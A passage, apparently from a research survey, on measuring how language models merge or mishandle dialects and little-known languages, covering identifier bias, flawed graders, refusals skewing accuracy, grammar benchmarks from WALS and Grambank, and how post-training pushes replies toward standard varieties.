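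*CHALIS* deliberately uses sentences that could be either Czech or Slovak. They contain only the 2,339 words that appear among the 10,000 most frequent in both languages, and speakers confirmed that 655 of the sentences, including "Je to obrovský problém", were valid in both. Either label is correct for such a sentence, so the results show which language a program favours. The identifier OpenLID labelled 91% of the 655 sentences Czech, GlotLID 83% and fastText 38%.

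Speaker numbers are another sensible baseline besides an even split. Czech has about twice as many speakers as Slovak, so a program that guessed in proportion to speakers would answer "Czech" two-thirds of the time. GlotLID labelled 97% of the sentences shared by Portuguese and Galician as Portuguese, which is roughly the share expected with 250 million Portuguese speakers and 3 million Galician speakers. Portuguese may be a reasonable guess for any one of these sentences, but a developer who used GlotLID's labels to filter training data would lose nearly all the shared sentences from Galician.

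### Labels that do not fit the speakers

Catalogues of languages differ on where one language ends. ISO 639-3 gives Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian separate codes, while Glottolog, a catalogue from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology, lists them as standard forms of one language. Glottolog relies mainly on whether speakers understand one another, while the ISO 639-3 criteria also include whether they have separate identities and literatures. A model that mistakes a Serbian text for Croatian therefore confuses two languages under ISO 639-3 but two forms of one language under Glottolog. Neither catalogue is simply wrong, because the boundaries between varieties are often gradual and can move over time, as Grieve and colleagues point out.

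Researchers can check for this by scoring the answers at both levels and seeing whether the conclusion still holds. They must also avoid mixing levels within one set of labels. *CommonLID* reports that some lines in its data carried both a macrolanguage code and the code of a language inside it, which would cause one of two correct answers to be marked wrong.

Some language codes cover several varieties, so a test that relies on them cannot detect when a model merges those varieties. Papiamento, a Caribbean creole, has one ISO 639-3 code but two spelling systems, one used in Aruba and the other in Curaçao and Bonaire, where people call it Papiamentu. *Beyond Bilingual* (2026) notes that GlotLID, which relies on that code, cannot tell the two spelling systems apart. Romansh, a language of about 40,000 people in Switzerland, has six varieties. According to *Robust Language Identification for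 Romansh Varieties* (2026), existing identifiers ignore Romansh or treat it as a single language, but a purpose-built classifier told the six varieties apart with 97% accuracy on texts similar to its training data. The varieties can therefore be distinguished in writing, but a test that took its labels from existing identifiers would miss the differences.

A list of labels can also leave people out. The standard database of English dialect features has entries for East Anglia and south-west England, but Oh and colleagues found none for Canadian English or standard British English. Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, tested programs that infer race from people's names. None of the programs could return "American Indian", "multiracial" or "other", so any label they gave the 2,000 voters in those categories, out of 19,998 in the sample, was wrong.

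A catch-all label is not enough to fix this. In an early Arabic collection, annotators could choose "general dialect" for sentences valid in several places, but some rarely used it and others used it whenever they were unsure. It is better to ask speakers what they call their own variety, allow several labels or none, and report how many texts fall outside the list.

### Graders that misjudge the dialect

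Rating translations by hand is slow, so researchers often use COMET, a neural network that predicts how people would rate a translation. Jon and colleagues found it unsuitable for Arabic dialects. COMET has no setting for the target language, so its score cannot reflect that someone asked for Egyptian Arabic. Even the version that also compares the output with a human translation mostly scored Modern Standard Arabic higher when given a correct dialect translation for comparison. A model that ignores the request and writes the standard variety can therefore score higher than one that writes the requested dialect. Word frequency also distorts similarity scores based on a model's internal representations.

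The remedy was to check which automatic scores agreed with the hand ratings of meaning and dialect. BLEU and ChrF, which count the words or letter sequences that an output shares with a human translation, agreed well, as did a GPT-5-nano judge whose prompt reserved half the points for dialect. However, the comparison covered only four systems, so a correlation had to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant. BLEU and ChrF also penalise correct dialect that differs from the human translation, which happens often because Arabic dialects have no standard spelling.

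A language identifier can fail as a grader too. In *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues*, Al Kautsar, Almheiri and colleagues (2026) had models continue short conversations in the dialects of 13 countries, then used GlotLID to check the dialect of the replies and GPT-5 to judge their overall quality. GPT-5's own replies in the dialects of the United Arab Emirates, Yemen, Sudan and Libya scored 0 with GlotLID and between 0.92 and 0.95 out of 1 with GPT-5 as the judge.

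The zeros arose because GlotLID's labels don't match countries. For the Emirates, the correct label was Gulf Arabic, but in a sample conversation about holiday greetings, GlotLID labeled the replies of all three models as Najdi, the dialect of central Saudi Arabia. Saudi Arabia is also hard to label, because people there speak Najdi, Hijazi and, in the east, a dialect close to Emirati. When the researchers accepted any dialect from the right region, GPT-5 scored 0.61 for the Gulf.

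One sign of the fault was that every model whose results they broke down by country, including weak ones, scored zero on these four. Another check is to run the grader on text written by native speakers. If that text also scores zero, the grader is wrong.

The GPT-5 judge did poorly on a check of this kind. Al Kautsar and colleagues also had models translate the conversations from Modern Standard Arabic into dialect. The judge gave the native speakers' translations 3.86 out of 5 overall and GPT-5's 4.53. Part of the gap may come from the speakers' instructions not to translate literally. But the judge also scored the speakers lower on dialect, 4.26 against 4.65, which suggests that it favours text like GPT-5's own. A comparison with human ratings covered meaning and fluency but not dialect. The judge agreed closely with people about most of GPT-5's translations, but its fluency scores for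 Qwen3-8B's Emirati translations differed from the human ratings by 3.4 points on average, out of a possible 4.

### Answers that the model declines to give

Researchers often compute accuracy only over the questions that a model answers, which can be misleading. When Pipal and colleagues tested programs on about 18,000 North Carolina voters who had stated their race, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest accuracy, 89.3%, but it labelled only half of the voters. For the rest, it mostly refused or answered "Unknown". An older program, pyethnicity, got 90.0% right on the voters that both labelled, and 94.1% on the half it was most confident about.

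The share of voters Haiku left without a label also varied by group: 75% of Black voters, 67.5% of White voters, 29.4% of Asian voters and 18.2% of Hispanic voters. Haiku was right about 67.2% of the Black voters it labelled, but they made up only 16.8% of all Black voters in the sample.

A model's refusals could hide merging in the same way. If it declines the hardest questions about B, its remaining answers make it look better at B than it is. Refusals to guess someone's race come partly from safety training, so they may be rarer for questions about dialect. Researchers can still check for this easily by adding a "no answer" column to the confusion matrix and reporting each group's accuracy next to the share of questions the model answered. The prompt should stay the same, because Haiku refused 99% of names under one wording.

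Missing answers can distort a comparison even when every label is right. Haiku tended to answer "Unknown" for older Black voters, so the Black voters it did label were younger than average. This inflated the age gap between White and Black voters, which came out at 10.3 years instead of 4.3. Pipal and colleagues separated the causes by recomputing the gap with the true race of the voters Haiku had labelled. Missing answers accounted for 4.4 of the 6.0 extra years, and wrong labels accounted for the rest.

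### Differences that shrink when a program sorts the groups

Researchers may need a program to sort texts or people into two groups before comparing them. If they treat the program's most likely label as true, the groups tend to look more alike than they are, because each sorted group contains some members of the other.

Suppose that a share a of the texts labelled A really come from B, and a share b of those labelled B really come from A. If the true averages are μ(A) and μ(B), the texts labelled A average (1 − a)μ(A) + aμ(B), and those labelled B average (1 − b)μ(B) + bμ(A). The measured difference is therefore

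(1 − a − b) × (μ(A) − μ(B)).

In the worked example, 156 texts from A or B were labelled A, but 60 of them are really B, so a is 0.38. Of the 38 labelled B, 2 are really A, so b is 0.05. If 20% of A's writers and 60% of B's mention some custom, the true difference is 40 points, but the measured difference is 22.5. Someone who sorted a model's replies this way could conclude that the model merges A and B, even though the sorting caused much of the similarity.

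Pipal and colleagues measured the effect on real data. In their sample, 73.3% of Black voters and 20.4% of White voters were registered Democrats, a gap of 52.9 points. When race was taken from the programs' labels, the gap was only 19 to 34 points. Using the programs' probabilities instead of their most likely labels understated the gap even more, by 58–81%. BIRDiE, a statistical method that estimates race and party together, came closest at 54.1 points, but it assumes that names are unrelated to party among people of the same race and place.

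If no such method is available, researchers can measure a and b on a sample with known labels and divide the measured difference by 1 − a − b. The correction works only if the labelling errors are unrelated to what is being compared, and Haiku's age gap shows that they sometimes are related.

### More difference than people show

A bigger difference between groups is not always a better result, since a model can also turn groups into caricatures. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, had four models answer survey questions in the role of people with a given age, sex, education and so on. Their measure is the share of all variation in the answers that group membership explains:

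η² = V(between) / (V(between) + V(within)).

Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the models' answers.

Like the simpler ratio of the two variances, η² rises when a model makes the people within each group more alike, so a high value does not by itself prove that the model has pushed the groups apart.

The prompt can determine whether a model merges countries or exaggerates their differences. *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (Chae, Choi and colleagues, 2026) measured how far each country's answers lie from the average of all countries and divided the result by the same figure for real respondents. A score below 100% means that the model merges countries, and a score above 100% means that it exaggerates their differences. When the prompt named only the country, four models scored between 184% and 501%. When it added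 a detailed invented personality, the same models scored between 14% and 59%. The personalities came from a list that took no account of country, which may explain much of the merging. Yet in six of eight comparisons, the detailed prompts also gave the answers closest to each country's real ones, so a test of closeness alone would have favoured the prompts that merged countries most.

This score measures only the size of the differences between countries, so a model that swapped the answers of Germany and India could still score 100%. Researchers should also check that the countries come out in the right order.

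Human reference data can also show where a model gets a dialect wrong. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (Dunlap and McCoy, 2026) compares interviews with speakers of this dialect to interviews generated by models. "Ain't" appeared in 85 of every 10,000 human sentences, 254 of Gemma 2's and 0.7 of GPT-4o mini's. But Gemma used the habitual "be", as in "He be doing too much" (he is always doing too much), only about a sixth as often as the speakers did. A single dialect score could average Gemma's two errors into a good score, so it is better to compare each feature separately.

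Where there is no collection of real speech, speakers can judge the text. The annotator guidelines in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) treat it as a fault when a text piles up dialect features in ways a real speaker would not. The judges should come from the group itself. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes research in which models asked to answer as members of a group gave answers closer to outsiders' expectations of the group than to what its members say. For small peoples, researchers will usually have to collect the reference data themselves, since the large surveys sample by country.

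### Familiar texts and tiny samples

A model may have seen the test during training. Jon and colleagues used MADAR, a collection of Arabic translations that has been public since 2018, and could not find out whether the models had trained on it. A model that had memorised the translations would seem able to write dialects that it otherwise cannot. This casts some doubt on Jais-2-70B's high score for Egyptian dialect, but memorisation would not explain EuroLLM-9B's low one. Chen and colleagues used only recent waves of their American survey, from 2016 to 2024, which reduces the risk but does not remove it. A more reliable check is to have speakers write new texts after a model's training has ended. If the model does much worse on those than on equally difficult public texts, it has probably memorised the public ones.

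New texts are expensive, so tests of small varieties are often tiny. The CommonLID team found three language classes with only one or two lines each, none of them in the intended language, and macro F1 would have given these the same weight as any other class. Even a dozen texts give only a rough estimate. Keleg and Magdy asked Arabic speakers to check tweets that had been scored as errors when a classifier assigned them to the speakers' dialect. Sudanese speakers accepted 5 of 12 as their dialect, and Saudi speakers accepted 97 of 132. The 95% Wilson interval for the Sudanese rate is 19% to 68%, so the true rate might be close to the Saudi rate of 73% or only about a quarter of it. Researchers should report the number of texts beside every score and leave classes that are too small to measure out of the average.

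## What do models say about the grammar of little-known languages?

Grammar allows a broader test of merging than dialect or custom, because linguists have recorded the same features for thousands of languages. The features in the World Atlas of Language Structures (WALS) range from the number of consonants to the way a language marks the plural. Using published descriptions, linguists have filled in 76,475 of the roughly 511,000 combinations of language and feature, about 15%.

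### Turning the atlas into questions

In February 2026, *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* turned these entries into multiple-choice questions. Each feature became one question with a gap for the language's name, and its values in the atlas became the options. The paper spelled out cryptic labels, so "NegSOV" became "Negative word before the subject, object, and verb". It prompted models to pick one option without explaining.

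One question is whether a language has a single word for "hand" and "arm" or a separate word for each. English has two words, while Russian *ruka* covers both. In the atlas, 389 of 617 languages have separate words and 228 have one. A model that always answered "separate words" would be right 63% of the time, and one that flipped a coin would be right 50% of the time. The coin flip would still get the higher macro F1, 0.49 compared with 0.39, because the fixed answer never identifies the languages with a single word.

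The study tested three models from 2024 and early 2025 and averaged the scores over all 192 features:

| | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always the commonest value | 0.539 | not reported |
| GPT-4o | 0.367 | 0.228 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.265 | 0.157 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.246 | 0.129 |
| Random choice | 0.234 | not reported |

All three models had lower accuracy than a rule that uses no information about any particular language, and Gemma's accuracy was barely better than guessing. The macro F1 column has no values for the two baselines, so it can only rank the models against one another.

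Accuracy rose with a language's digital presence, which the study measured on a six-level scale of available text and data. Across 100 languages that the atlas's editors chose for their diversity, the rank correlation between this level and GPT-4o's accuracy was 0.734, where 1 means identical rankings. It was 0.710 for Llama and 0.598 for Gemma. Across all the languages, the correlation was about 0.2, probably because many of them have just a few entries, so their scores depend heavily on luck. Within the 100-language sample, GPT-4o's accuracy ranged from 70% on Modern Hebrew and English to 25% on Maricopa, an indigenous language of Arizona.

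A smaller experiment gives weaker support for the same link. In *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues, 2025), six models had to form plurals of invented words in four languages. They did better in English and Spanish than in Catalan and Greek. But English and Spanish also have the simplest grammar of the four by the study's measure, so only the comparison between Catalan and Greek can separate the effect of community size from that of grammatical complexity.

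### Why the commonest value does not explain the errors

The WALS study concludes that the models capture broad patterns across languages but not the details of individual ones. If they knew the broad patterns and relied on them, they would give the world's most common value whenever they were unsure, and their accuracy would be at least 0.539.

The scores also limit how often a model can have given the most common value. If a model gave it in a share s of its answers, about 53.9% of those answers would be right even without any information about the languages, adding 0.539 × s to the model's accuracy. GPT-4o's accuracy was 0.367, so s was at most 0.367 / 0.539, or 68%. The limit is 49% for Llama and 46% for Gemma. These limits are approximate because they assume that a model gives the most common value about equally often for every feature. Still, GPT-4o must have given another value in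 at least about a third of its answers, and the other two models in at least half. The models may be able to identify the most common value but not use it, which researchers could check by asking them.

### Which default are the models using?

A model that doesn't know a language's grammar might give the English value, since English dominates its training text. It might instead give the value of a large relative or neighbour, which would be merging. It might also pick the first option in the list or misunderstand the question's terms. Researchers can tell these causes apart by comparing the model's wrong answers with the answers each cause would produce.

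A hypothetical small language B uses verb-object-subject order, while its large relative uses verb-subject-object order. The researcher shuffles the seven options so that "object, verb, subject" comes first.

| Model's answer about B | Default that it matches |
|---|---|
| Subject, object, verb | The world's commonest order |
| Subject, verb, object | English |
| Verb, subject, object | The large relative |
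| Object, verb, subject | The first option listed |
| Object, subject, verb, or no dominant order | None of these |

As with the borrowing rate, a default counts only if it matches the wrong answers far more often than chance, which here is one time in six. The question about hands and arms is much less useful because English and most other languages have separate words for them, so a wrong answer of "separate words" fits both the English default and the most common value.

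Defaults will often overlap like this, so a researcher can estimate all their effects at once with a choice model. The probability that the model picks option v is

P(v) = exp(β₁C(v) + β₂E(v) + β₃R(v) + β₄F(v) + β₅T(v)) / Z,

where C(v) is 1 if v is the world's commonest value and 0 otherwise. E, R, F and T do the same for the English value, the relative's value, the first option listed and the true value, and Z is the sum of the numerator over all the options. If exp(β₃) is 3, the model is three times as likely to choose an option because the large relative has it, other things being equal. The values for English and the relative should be the model's own answers about those languages, even when they are wrong, because a model that borrows will copy its own beliefs.

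Misunderstanding the terms in a question doesn't favor any particular answer, but it causes errors even about languages that the model clearly knows. On the WALS benchmark, Gemma answered only 39% of the questions about English correctly, Llama 50% and GPT-4o 70%, although all three write English fluently. One question asks whether a language has a small, moderately small, average, moderately large or large number of consonants. A model may know that English has 24 and still not know that the atlas counts 19 to 25 as average. GPT-4o's 30% error rate on English is therefore a rough estimate of how often the questions themselves cause it to make errors. Its error rate on Maricopa was 75%, so most of those errors must have another cause.

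*Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) describes earlier evidence that asking models about grammar understates their grammatical knowledge. Researchers compared the probabilities that models assign to correct and incorrect English sentences, and found knowledge that the same models failed to express in a chat.

The evidence that models default to English grammar is indirect. Similarity to English was the third-best predictor of accuracy in the WALS study, behind the size of a language's Wikipedia and its digital resources. A model that defaulted to English would produce this pattern, but so would one trained on more text in languages that resemble English. The study doesn't report which wrong answers the models chose, so its scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

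Some models also tend to answer that a feature is present. *Typological Feature Prediction with Large Language Models* (Wang, Ng and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,200 pairs of a language and a yes-or-no feature from URIEL+, a database that combines WALS with several others. The prompt gave only the language's name, codes, family and region. Llama-3.1-70B answered "present" for 79% of the features that were present and 68% of those that were absent. Always giving the more common value would wrongly mark only 12% of the absent features as present. Fukui's models made a similar error when they attributed features to writing systems that lack them. But Gemma-4-31B answered "present" for only 52% of the present features and 20% of the absent ones, so a default found in one model may not hold for another.

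### What newer models know

*Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning* (Zhang, Aycock and Miyao, 2026) uses Grambank, a newer database that records 195 mostly yes-or-no features for 2,467 languages. It tests models on 195 languages, using 22 features that a reader could work out from translated sentences, such as the order of noun and numeral. Given only the language's name, GPT-5.6 Luna was right 82.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for always giving the most common value. Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6-27B, two smaller models that anyone can download, also clearly beat that baseline.

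Even a perfect model would not score 100%, because the Grambank database contains errors. *Neural models as typologists* (Östling, 2023) reports that two people coded the same Grambank entry in 7,876 cases. They gave the same value in 48% of these and different values in 7%, so they agreed 87% of the time when both gave a value. If coders err independently on yes-or-no features, each is right about 93% of the time, and a perfect model would match the database at about that rate.

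GPT-5.6 Luna's result does not show that models have learned the grammar of little-known languages, because all 195 languages have professionally translated test sentences, which most languages in WALS lack. Given 16 sentences with English translations, the three models could name 59% to 80% of the languages. Zhang and colleagues also asked 3,775 questions, covering all 195 features, about the 24 languages that no model could reliably identify. Neither Gemma 4 nor Qwen3.6 beat the most-common-value rule on these questions.

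Other tests of obscure languages gave similar results. In Murawaki (2026), *言語記述・比較研究のための LLMベンチマークの自動生成*, a Japanese paper on generating such benchmarks automatically, GPT-5-mini got 54.5% of 200 Grambank questions right from memory, and Qwen3-30B got 52.5%. The questions covered 38 mostly little-known languages, such as Gwama and Hanis. Always answering "0", which usually means the feature is absent, would have scored 63.5%. In the URIEL+ test, GPT-5.5 had a macro F1 of 0.661, about the same as the 0.653 from the most-common-value rule. Recent models thus know much more about the grammar of languages they can recognise, but on obscure languages they still do about as well as a fixed answer, or worse.

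Zhang and colleagues also tested which grammar a model assumes by default. They gave it sentences in an unnamed language with translations, but used a cipher to replace the letters of the unnamed language. The cipher reduced the share of Latin-alphabet languages that Gemma 4 could name from 64% to zero. The researchers then changed the language of the translations. When the translations were in Japanese, which puts the verb last, Gemma 4 wrongly said that 74% of the languages that don't put the verb last do so. Without any translations, it made this error for 15%.

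Across 15 translation languages, adding the translations made the models more likely to give the translation language's value, by 20 percentage points for Gemma 4 and 14 for Qwen3.6. In one case, when the Hausa phrase *watanni uku* (literally "months three") was in ordinary spelling, Qwen3.6 recognised Hausa and gave the right order of noun and numeral. With the cipher, it matched the phrase word by word to "three months" and gave the English order.

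This is direct evidence that a model can give an unfamiliar language the grammar of a familiar one. But the familiar language was in the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show that a model answering from memory would borrow from English or from a large related language. None of these studies checks whether a model's wrong answers about a small language would be right for its large relative, so this kind of merging remains untested for grammar.

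### Answering from documents

If a model doesn't know a language's grammar, a researcher can supply evidence. Wang, Ng and colleagues tested this on the URIEL+ database by giving the model the language's other known features and the values from nearby languages. This raised GPT-5.5's macro F1 from 0.661 to 0.900, compared with 0.821 for SoftImpute, a statistical method that fills gaps in the database from its overall patterns. When they also supplied evidence from related languages, the gap between the best and worst documented languages fell from 0.071 to 0.012.

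This method encourages the model to borrow from neighbouring languages, which works because they are usually alike. It is therefore riskier for a language that differs from its neighbours. Wang, Ng and colleagues could test only entries that linguists had already filled in, and they note that the missing 87% may contain more unusual cases.

A description of the language itself is better evidence. *From MTEB to MTOB* (2024) had a program find the relevant paragraphs in a published grammar and a language model extract the feature's value from them. Murawaki gave models the passage that Grambank cites for each answer, which raised GPT-5-mini's score from 54.5% to 65.5% and Qwen3-30B's from 52.5% to 63.0%. Even then, the models scored about as well as a baseline that always answers "0". Some passages were garbled or came from the wrong page, and the models sometimes answered "unknown", which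 the test always counted as wrong.

In September 2026, Yang, Hammerly and colleagues, in *LLM Agents as Computational Typologists*, gave the model more freedom to search. Their program, AutoTypologist, is an agent, meaning that a language model chooses each step and carries it out with tools. It reads a grammar's table of contents, plans which sections to consult, and searches both the text and the example sentences. It records each finding with its source and can continue for up to ten rounds. The same model then tries to disprove its own conclusion.

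The researchers ran the agent on 25 grammars from 14 language families and compared its answers with Grambank's. They used weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores of the possible answers, weighted by how common each answer is. Always giving the most common value scored 62.5 out of 100. With only example sentences, each with a word-by-word gloss and a translation, GPT-5.4-mini scored 58.5 and Qwen3.6-27B 63.8. Every model did even worse from memory alone. With the grammar's text, GPT-5.4-mini scored 69.1 and Qwen3.6-27B 70.7. The models therefore benefited more from a linguist's explanation than from examples, and giving them both did not reliably help.

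Yang and colleagues checked 180 of the agent's mismatches with Grambank by hand. The recurring errors were failures to find the right passage or to interpret it, and none of the patterns they describe involves another language's grammar:

- In Papuan Malay, the agent counted *suda*, *masi* and *blum* as auxiliary verbs, although the grammar analyses them as adverbs.
- In Japhug, a language of China, it missed a way of forming nouns from verbs because the grammar calls these forms "object participles".
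- In Ik, a language of Uganda, it said that there was no past tense because the language combines several markers instead of having a single one.

So misunderstood terms remain a problem even when the model has the right book.

The agent also handled missing information badly. Grambank uses "?" when a grammar has too little information to decide a feature's value. When Qwen3.6 got such an entry wrong, it answered "absent" 67% of the time and "present" 31%. People find this judgement hard too, since Grambank's paired coders disagreed about whether there was enough information in 25% of cases. Because "absent" is the most common value for most Grambank features, a model that treats missing information as absence will make poorly described languages look more like the typical language than the evidence warrants.

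## Why do models that understand a dialect answer in the standard variety?

Someone who writes to an assistant in Egyptian Arabic often gets a relevant answer in Modern Standard Arabic. The model understood the message, so it understands this variety much better than GPT-4o understood the grammar of Maricopa. It may answer in the standard variety because it can't write the dialect, or because it has learned to use the standard unless asked for another variety. Most of the evidence points to a learned default for Egyptian Arabic and African American English, and to a lack of ability for the dialect of Mainz.

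### Understanding and writing Arabic dialects

In 2024, Robinson and colleagues tested nine models on the dialects of eight countries, from Morocco to Kuwait. Their dialect fidelity score combines how dialectal a reply is with how well it fits the right country. When the prompt was in the dialect, almost all the scores were below 50%. When the prompt was in English and named the dialect, only GPT-4o scored above 13%, and only for half of the dialects.

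Native speakers of Egyptian and Syrian Arabic rated the output of GPT-4o and Cohere's Command R+. Both models wrote fluently and completed the task, but mostly in the wrong variety of Arabic. The more dialectal replies were no less fluent, so a trade-off between dialect and fluency does not explain the replies in Standard Arabic.

The wrong variety was usually Modern Standard Arabic, not another dialect. The dialectness of replies correlated with their fidelity scores at 0.91 for dialect prompts and 0.99 for English ones, partly because dialectness is one of the two factors in the fidelity score. But the researchers also read the replies and found that models wrote pure standard Arabic by default and something more dialectal only occasionally.

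Robinson and colleagues suspected that post-training was the cause, since the human-written answers that developers use for it are typically in the standard variety. Their evidence is mixed. The base versions of Cohere's Command models kept to the user's dialect better than the post-trained versions, but Llama 3.1 did about equally well before and after post-training. Part of the Command R+ base model's advantage in the speakers' ratings came from repeating the user's words.

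When the prompt included five example exchanges in the dialect, Command R+ scored higher on every task and type of text. Five exchanges cannot teach a model a dialect, so it must already have learned much of what it then wrote.

Naming the dialect can have a similar effect. In November 2026, Jon and colleagues had models translate English sentences into 15 Arabic dialects and the standard variety. One prompt asked for "Arabic" and the other named the dialect. Naming the dialect raised GPT-4.1-mini's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, from 6.0 to 23.6 out of 100 for Egyptian and from 4.8 to 20.8 for Syrian. The score rose for every dialect except Omani, where it fell from 21.0 to 18.6, perhaps because the Omani reference translations are close to standard Arabic.

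A request for "Arabic" gives a model little reason to write Egyptian, so the low scores with that prompt reflect a default, not a mistake. GPT-4.1-mini's BLEU score of 23.6 also understates its ability, since hand ratings of 100 Egyptian sentences gave it 96.3 out of 100 for meaning and 96.0 for dialect. EuroLLM-9B scored only 36.4 for dialect on the same sentences, even though the prompt named the dialect. GPT-4.1-mini did much worse on some other dialects, with BLEU scores of 7.6 for Tunisian, 10.6 for Moroccan and 11.6 for Algerian when the prompt named them. Missing ability may explain part of that gap, and BLEU's harshness towards variable spelling may explain another part.

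### Recognising the user's variety

To answer in a user's variety without being told its name, a model has to pick up on the features that set it apart. Mayor-Rocher, Pozo and colleagues (2025), in *Es igual pero no es lo mismo*, tested whether nine models could do this for seven varieties of Spanish. Their prompt told the model which region it came from and asked which of several phrasings sounded most natural. For standing up, for example, a speaker from Spain would choose *levantarse* and a Mexican *pararse*. The test had 20 questions on grammar and 10 on vocabulary. All nine models did best on the Spanish of Spain, as these three show:

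| Variety | GPT-4o, correct out of 30 | Gemma 2 9B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 29 | 25 | 24 |
| River Plate (Argentina and Uruguay) | 28 | 20 | 10 |
| Chile | 24 | 18 | 17 |
| Continental Caribbean | 22 | 18 | 16 |
| Mexico and Central America | 21 | 15 | 13 |
| Andes | 21 | 12 | 12 |
| Antilles | 21 | 14 | 11 |

The models did badly on Mexican Spanish, although it has the most speakers. Average scores for the seven varieties instead followed the number of words from the same countries in a collection of Spanish web text, with a correlation of 0.94. This fits the idea that models learn best the variety they see most, but a correlation over seven points is rough. With only 30 questions, the 95% Wilson interval for a score of 21 runs from 52% to 83%, so the order of the lower rows means little. Spain scored highest in every model, but all nine models answered the same questions,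 so a set that happened to be easier for Spain could also explain its lead.

People in Spain commonly say *este agua* ("this water"), although grammar books prescribe *esta agua*. On a question testing this difference, eight of the nine models chose the prescribed form when answering as a speaker from Spain, even though Spain's Spanish is the best-recognised variety.

Models also favour the best-documented varieties of English. Oh and colleagues tested models on nine national varieties and found them about as good at choosing the reply that suited the user's variety as at identifying the variety, with the best again averaging about 70%. The models tended to label Canadian and Philippine English as American, and Irish, Scottish and Indian English as British.

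The models made similar errors when the researchers had them rewrite American text in other varieties. They changed "eggplant" to the British "aubergine" for Australians, who accept "eggplant". They also gave Canadians "organise" instead of "organize", and gave Filipinos British spelling, although Philippine English follows American spelling. The models had even more trouble with grammar, reverting to American patterns when the prompt explicitly asked for other ones, so the researchers had to apply the grammatical rules one at a time.

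After Oh and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on their data, its accuracy at recognizing varieties in real texts from six countries rose from 38.9% to 58.3%. Training the model only to choose suitable replies also made it better at naming varieties, by 16 to 20 percentage points on short conversations, but training it only to name varieties made it worse at choosing replies, by 10.6 points on average. A model can apparently learn to label a variety from a few surface clues without learning which reply its speakers would expect.

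### What each stage of post-training changes

Comparing a base model with the finished assistant cannot show which stage of training produced the default. *Answering in the User's Variety* (Kou, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore follows ten families of open models whose developers published a version after each stage. Supervised fine-tuning came first, followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to the same prompt, making the preferred reply more probable relative to the other. In most families, reinforcement learning came last.

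The researchers wrote 287 requests, for example for advice or an explanation, and used rules to convert each into six varieties: British, Australian, African American, Appalachian and Singaporean English (Singlish), and Nigerian Pidgin. Each request also had a version in Standard American English, an informal one and a formal one. The models answered every version. Before scoring a reply, the researchers removed quotations and any run of four words that also appeared in the request, so models got no credit for copying the user's wording.

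The density D of a variety in a text is the share of opportunities at which the text uses one of the variety's features:

D = features used / (features used + places where the standard form appears instead).

The convergence ratio then compares how much the replies differ with how much the requests differ:

CR = [D(replies to dialect requests) − D(replies to standard requests)] / [D(dialect requests) − D(standard requests)].

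Suppose the dialect requests use dialect features at 60% of the opportunities and the standard requests at none. If the replies use them at 8% of the opportunities for dialect users and 2% for standard users, the ratio is (8 − 2)/(60 − 0) = 0.10. A ratio of 1 means the replies differ as much as the requests, and 0 means everyone gets the same kind of English. Few words in a short reply are spelled differently in the two varieties, so for British English the researchers counted features per 100 words.

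The ratios for British spelling fell in all five families of OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 models shown here, which come from the Allen Institute for AI:

| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference optimisation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.166 | 0.078 | 0.059 | 0.066 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.171 | 0.120 | 0.058 | 0.060 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.179 | 0.090 | 0.045 | 0.053 |
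| OLMo-2-32B | 0.196 | 0.126 | 0.091 | 0.096 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.129 | 0.121 | 0.099 | 0.095 |

Supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation both made replies more American, while reinforcement learning had little effect. Supervised fine-tuning accounts for most of the shift in OLMo-2-1B, but preference optimisation accounts for slightly more than half of it in OLMo-2-7B.

The comparison with the base model is less reliable than the comparison between the later stages, because a base model's behaviour depends on how researchers present the conversation. For informal English, OLMo-2-7B's base version had a ratio of 0.413 in the assistant's own chat format, but 0.023 in the study's overall comparison of stages. The format was the same before and after preference optimisation, which lowered convergence to informal English in all ten families and to British spelling in nine.

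Replies to formal requests, by contrast, stayed formal at every stage. OLMo-2-7B had a ratio of 0.141 for formal English after preference optimisation. The models therefore still adapted to users in the direction of formality after post-training.

African American English started much lower, with a ratio of 0.022 when OLMo-2-7B's base version continued the user's text, and fell close to zero after supervised fine-tuning. The base models already converged more to prestigious varieties than to stigmatised ones, in roughly the order that surveys of attitudes towards the varieties would predict. Post-training lowered convergence for all varieties but did not create that order.

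### Dialect on request

The finished models could nevertheless write African American English when asked. Kou and colleagues compared how often its features appeared in the models' replies and in real users' tweets. When the instruction asked for a reply in the user's variety, OLMo-2-7B used the features at 0.567 of the rate in the tweets, averaged over features, compared with 0.009 in its default replies. With the same instruction, Tülu-3-8B, another open model, reached 0.588 and OLMo-3-7B reached 0.411.

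So part of the collapse in output is a learned default rather than a missing ability. But the rates don't show that the requested replies were good, because a model can use a feature as often as real speakers do and still put it in the wrong places. Kou and colleagues also cite earlier work in which asking for imitation made replies more stereotyped.

Commercial assistants have a similar default, except with Nigerian Pidgin. On 2 October 2026, the researchers sent 100 requests in each variety to five assistants, including GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. The ratio for African American English was at most 0.009 in all five. For Nigerian Pidgin, it ranged from 0.116 for GPT-5.3 to 0.502 for Kimi-K2.5, higher than in any post-trained open model. Building an assistant therefore does not inevitably make it reply in the standard variety. Perhaps the assistants treat Nigerian Pidgin more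 like a separate language, in which a user expects an answer, but the study did not test that explanation.

### What preference training rewards

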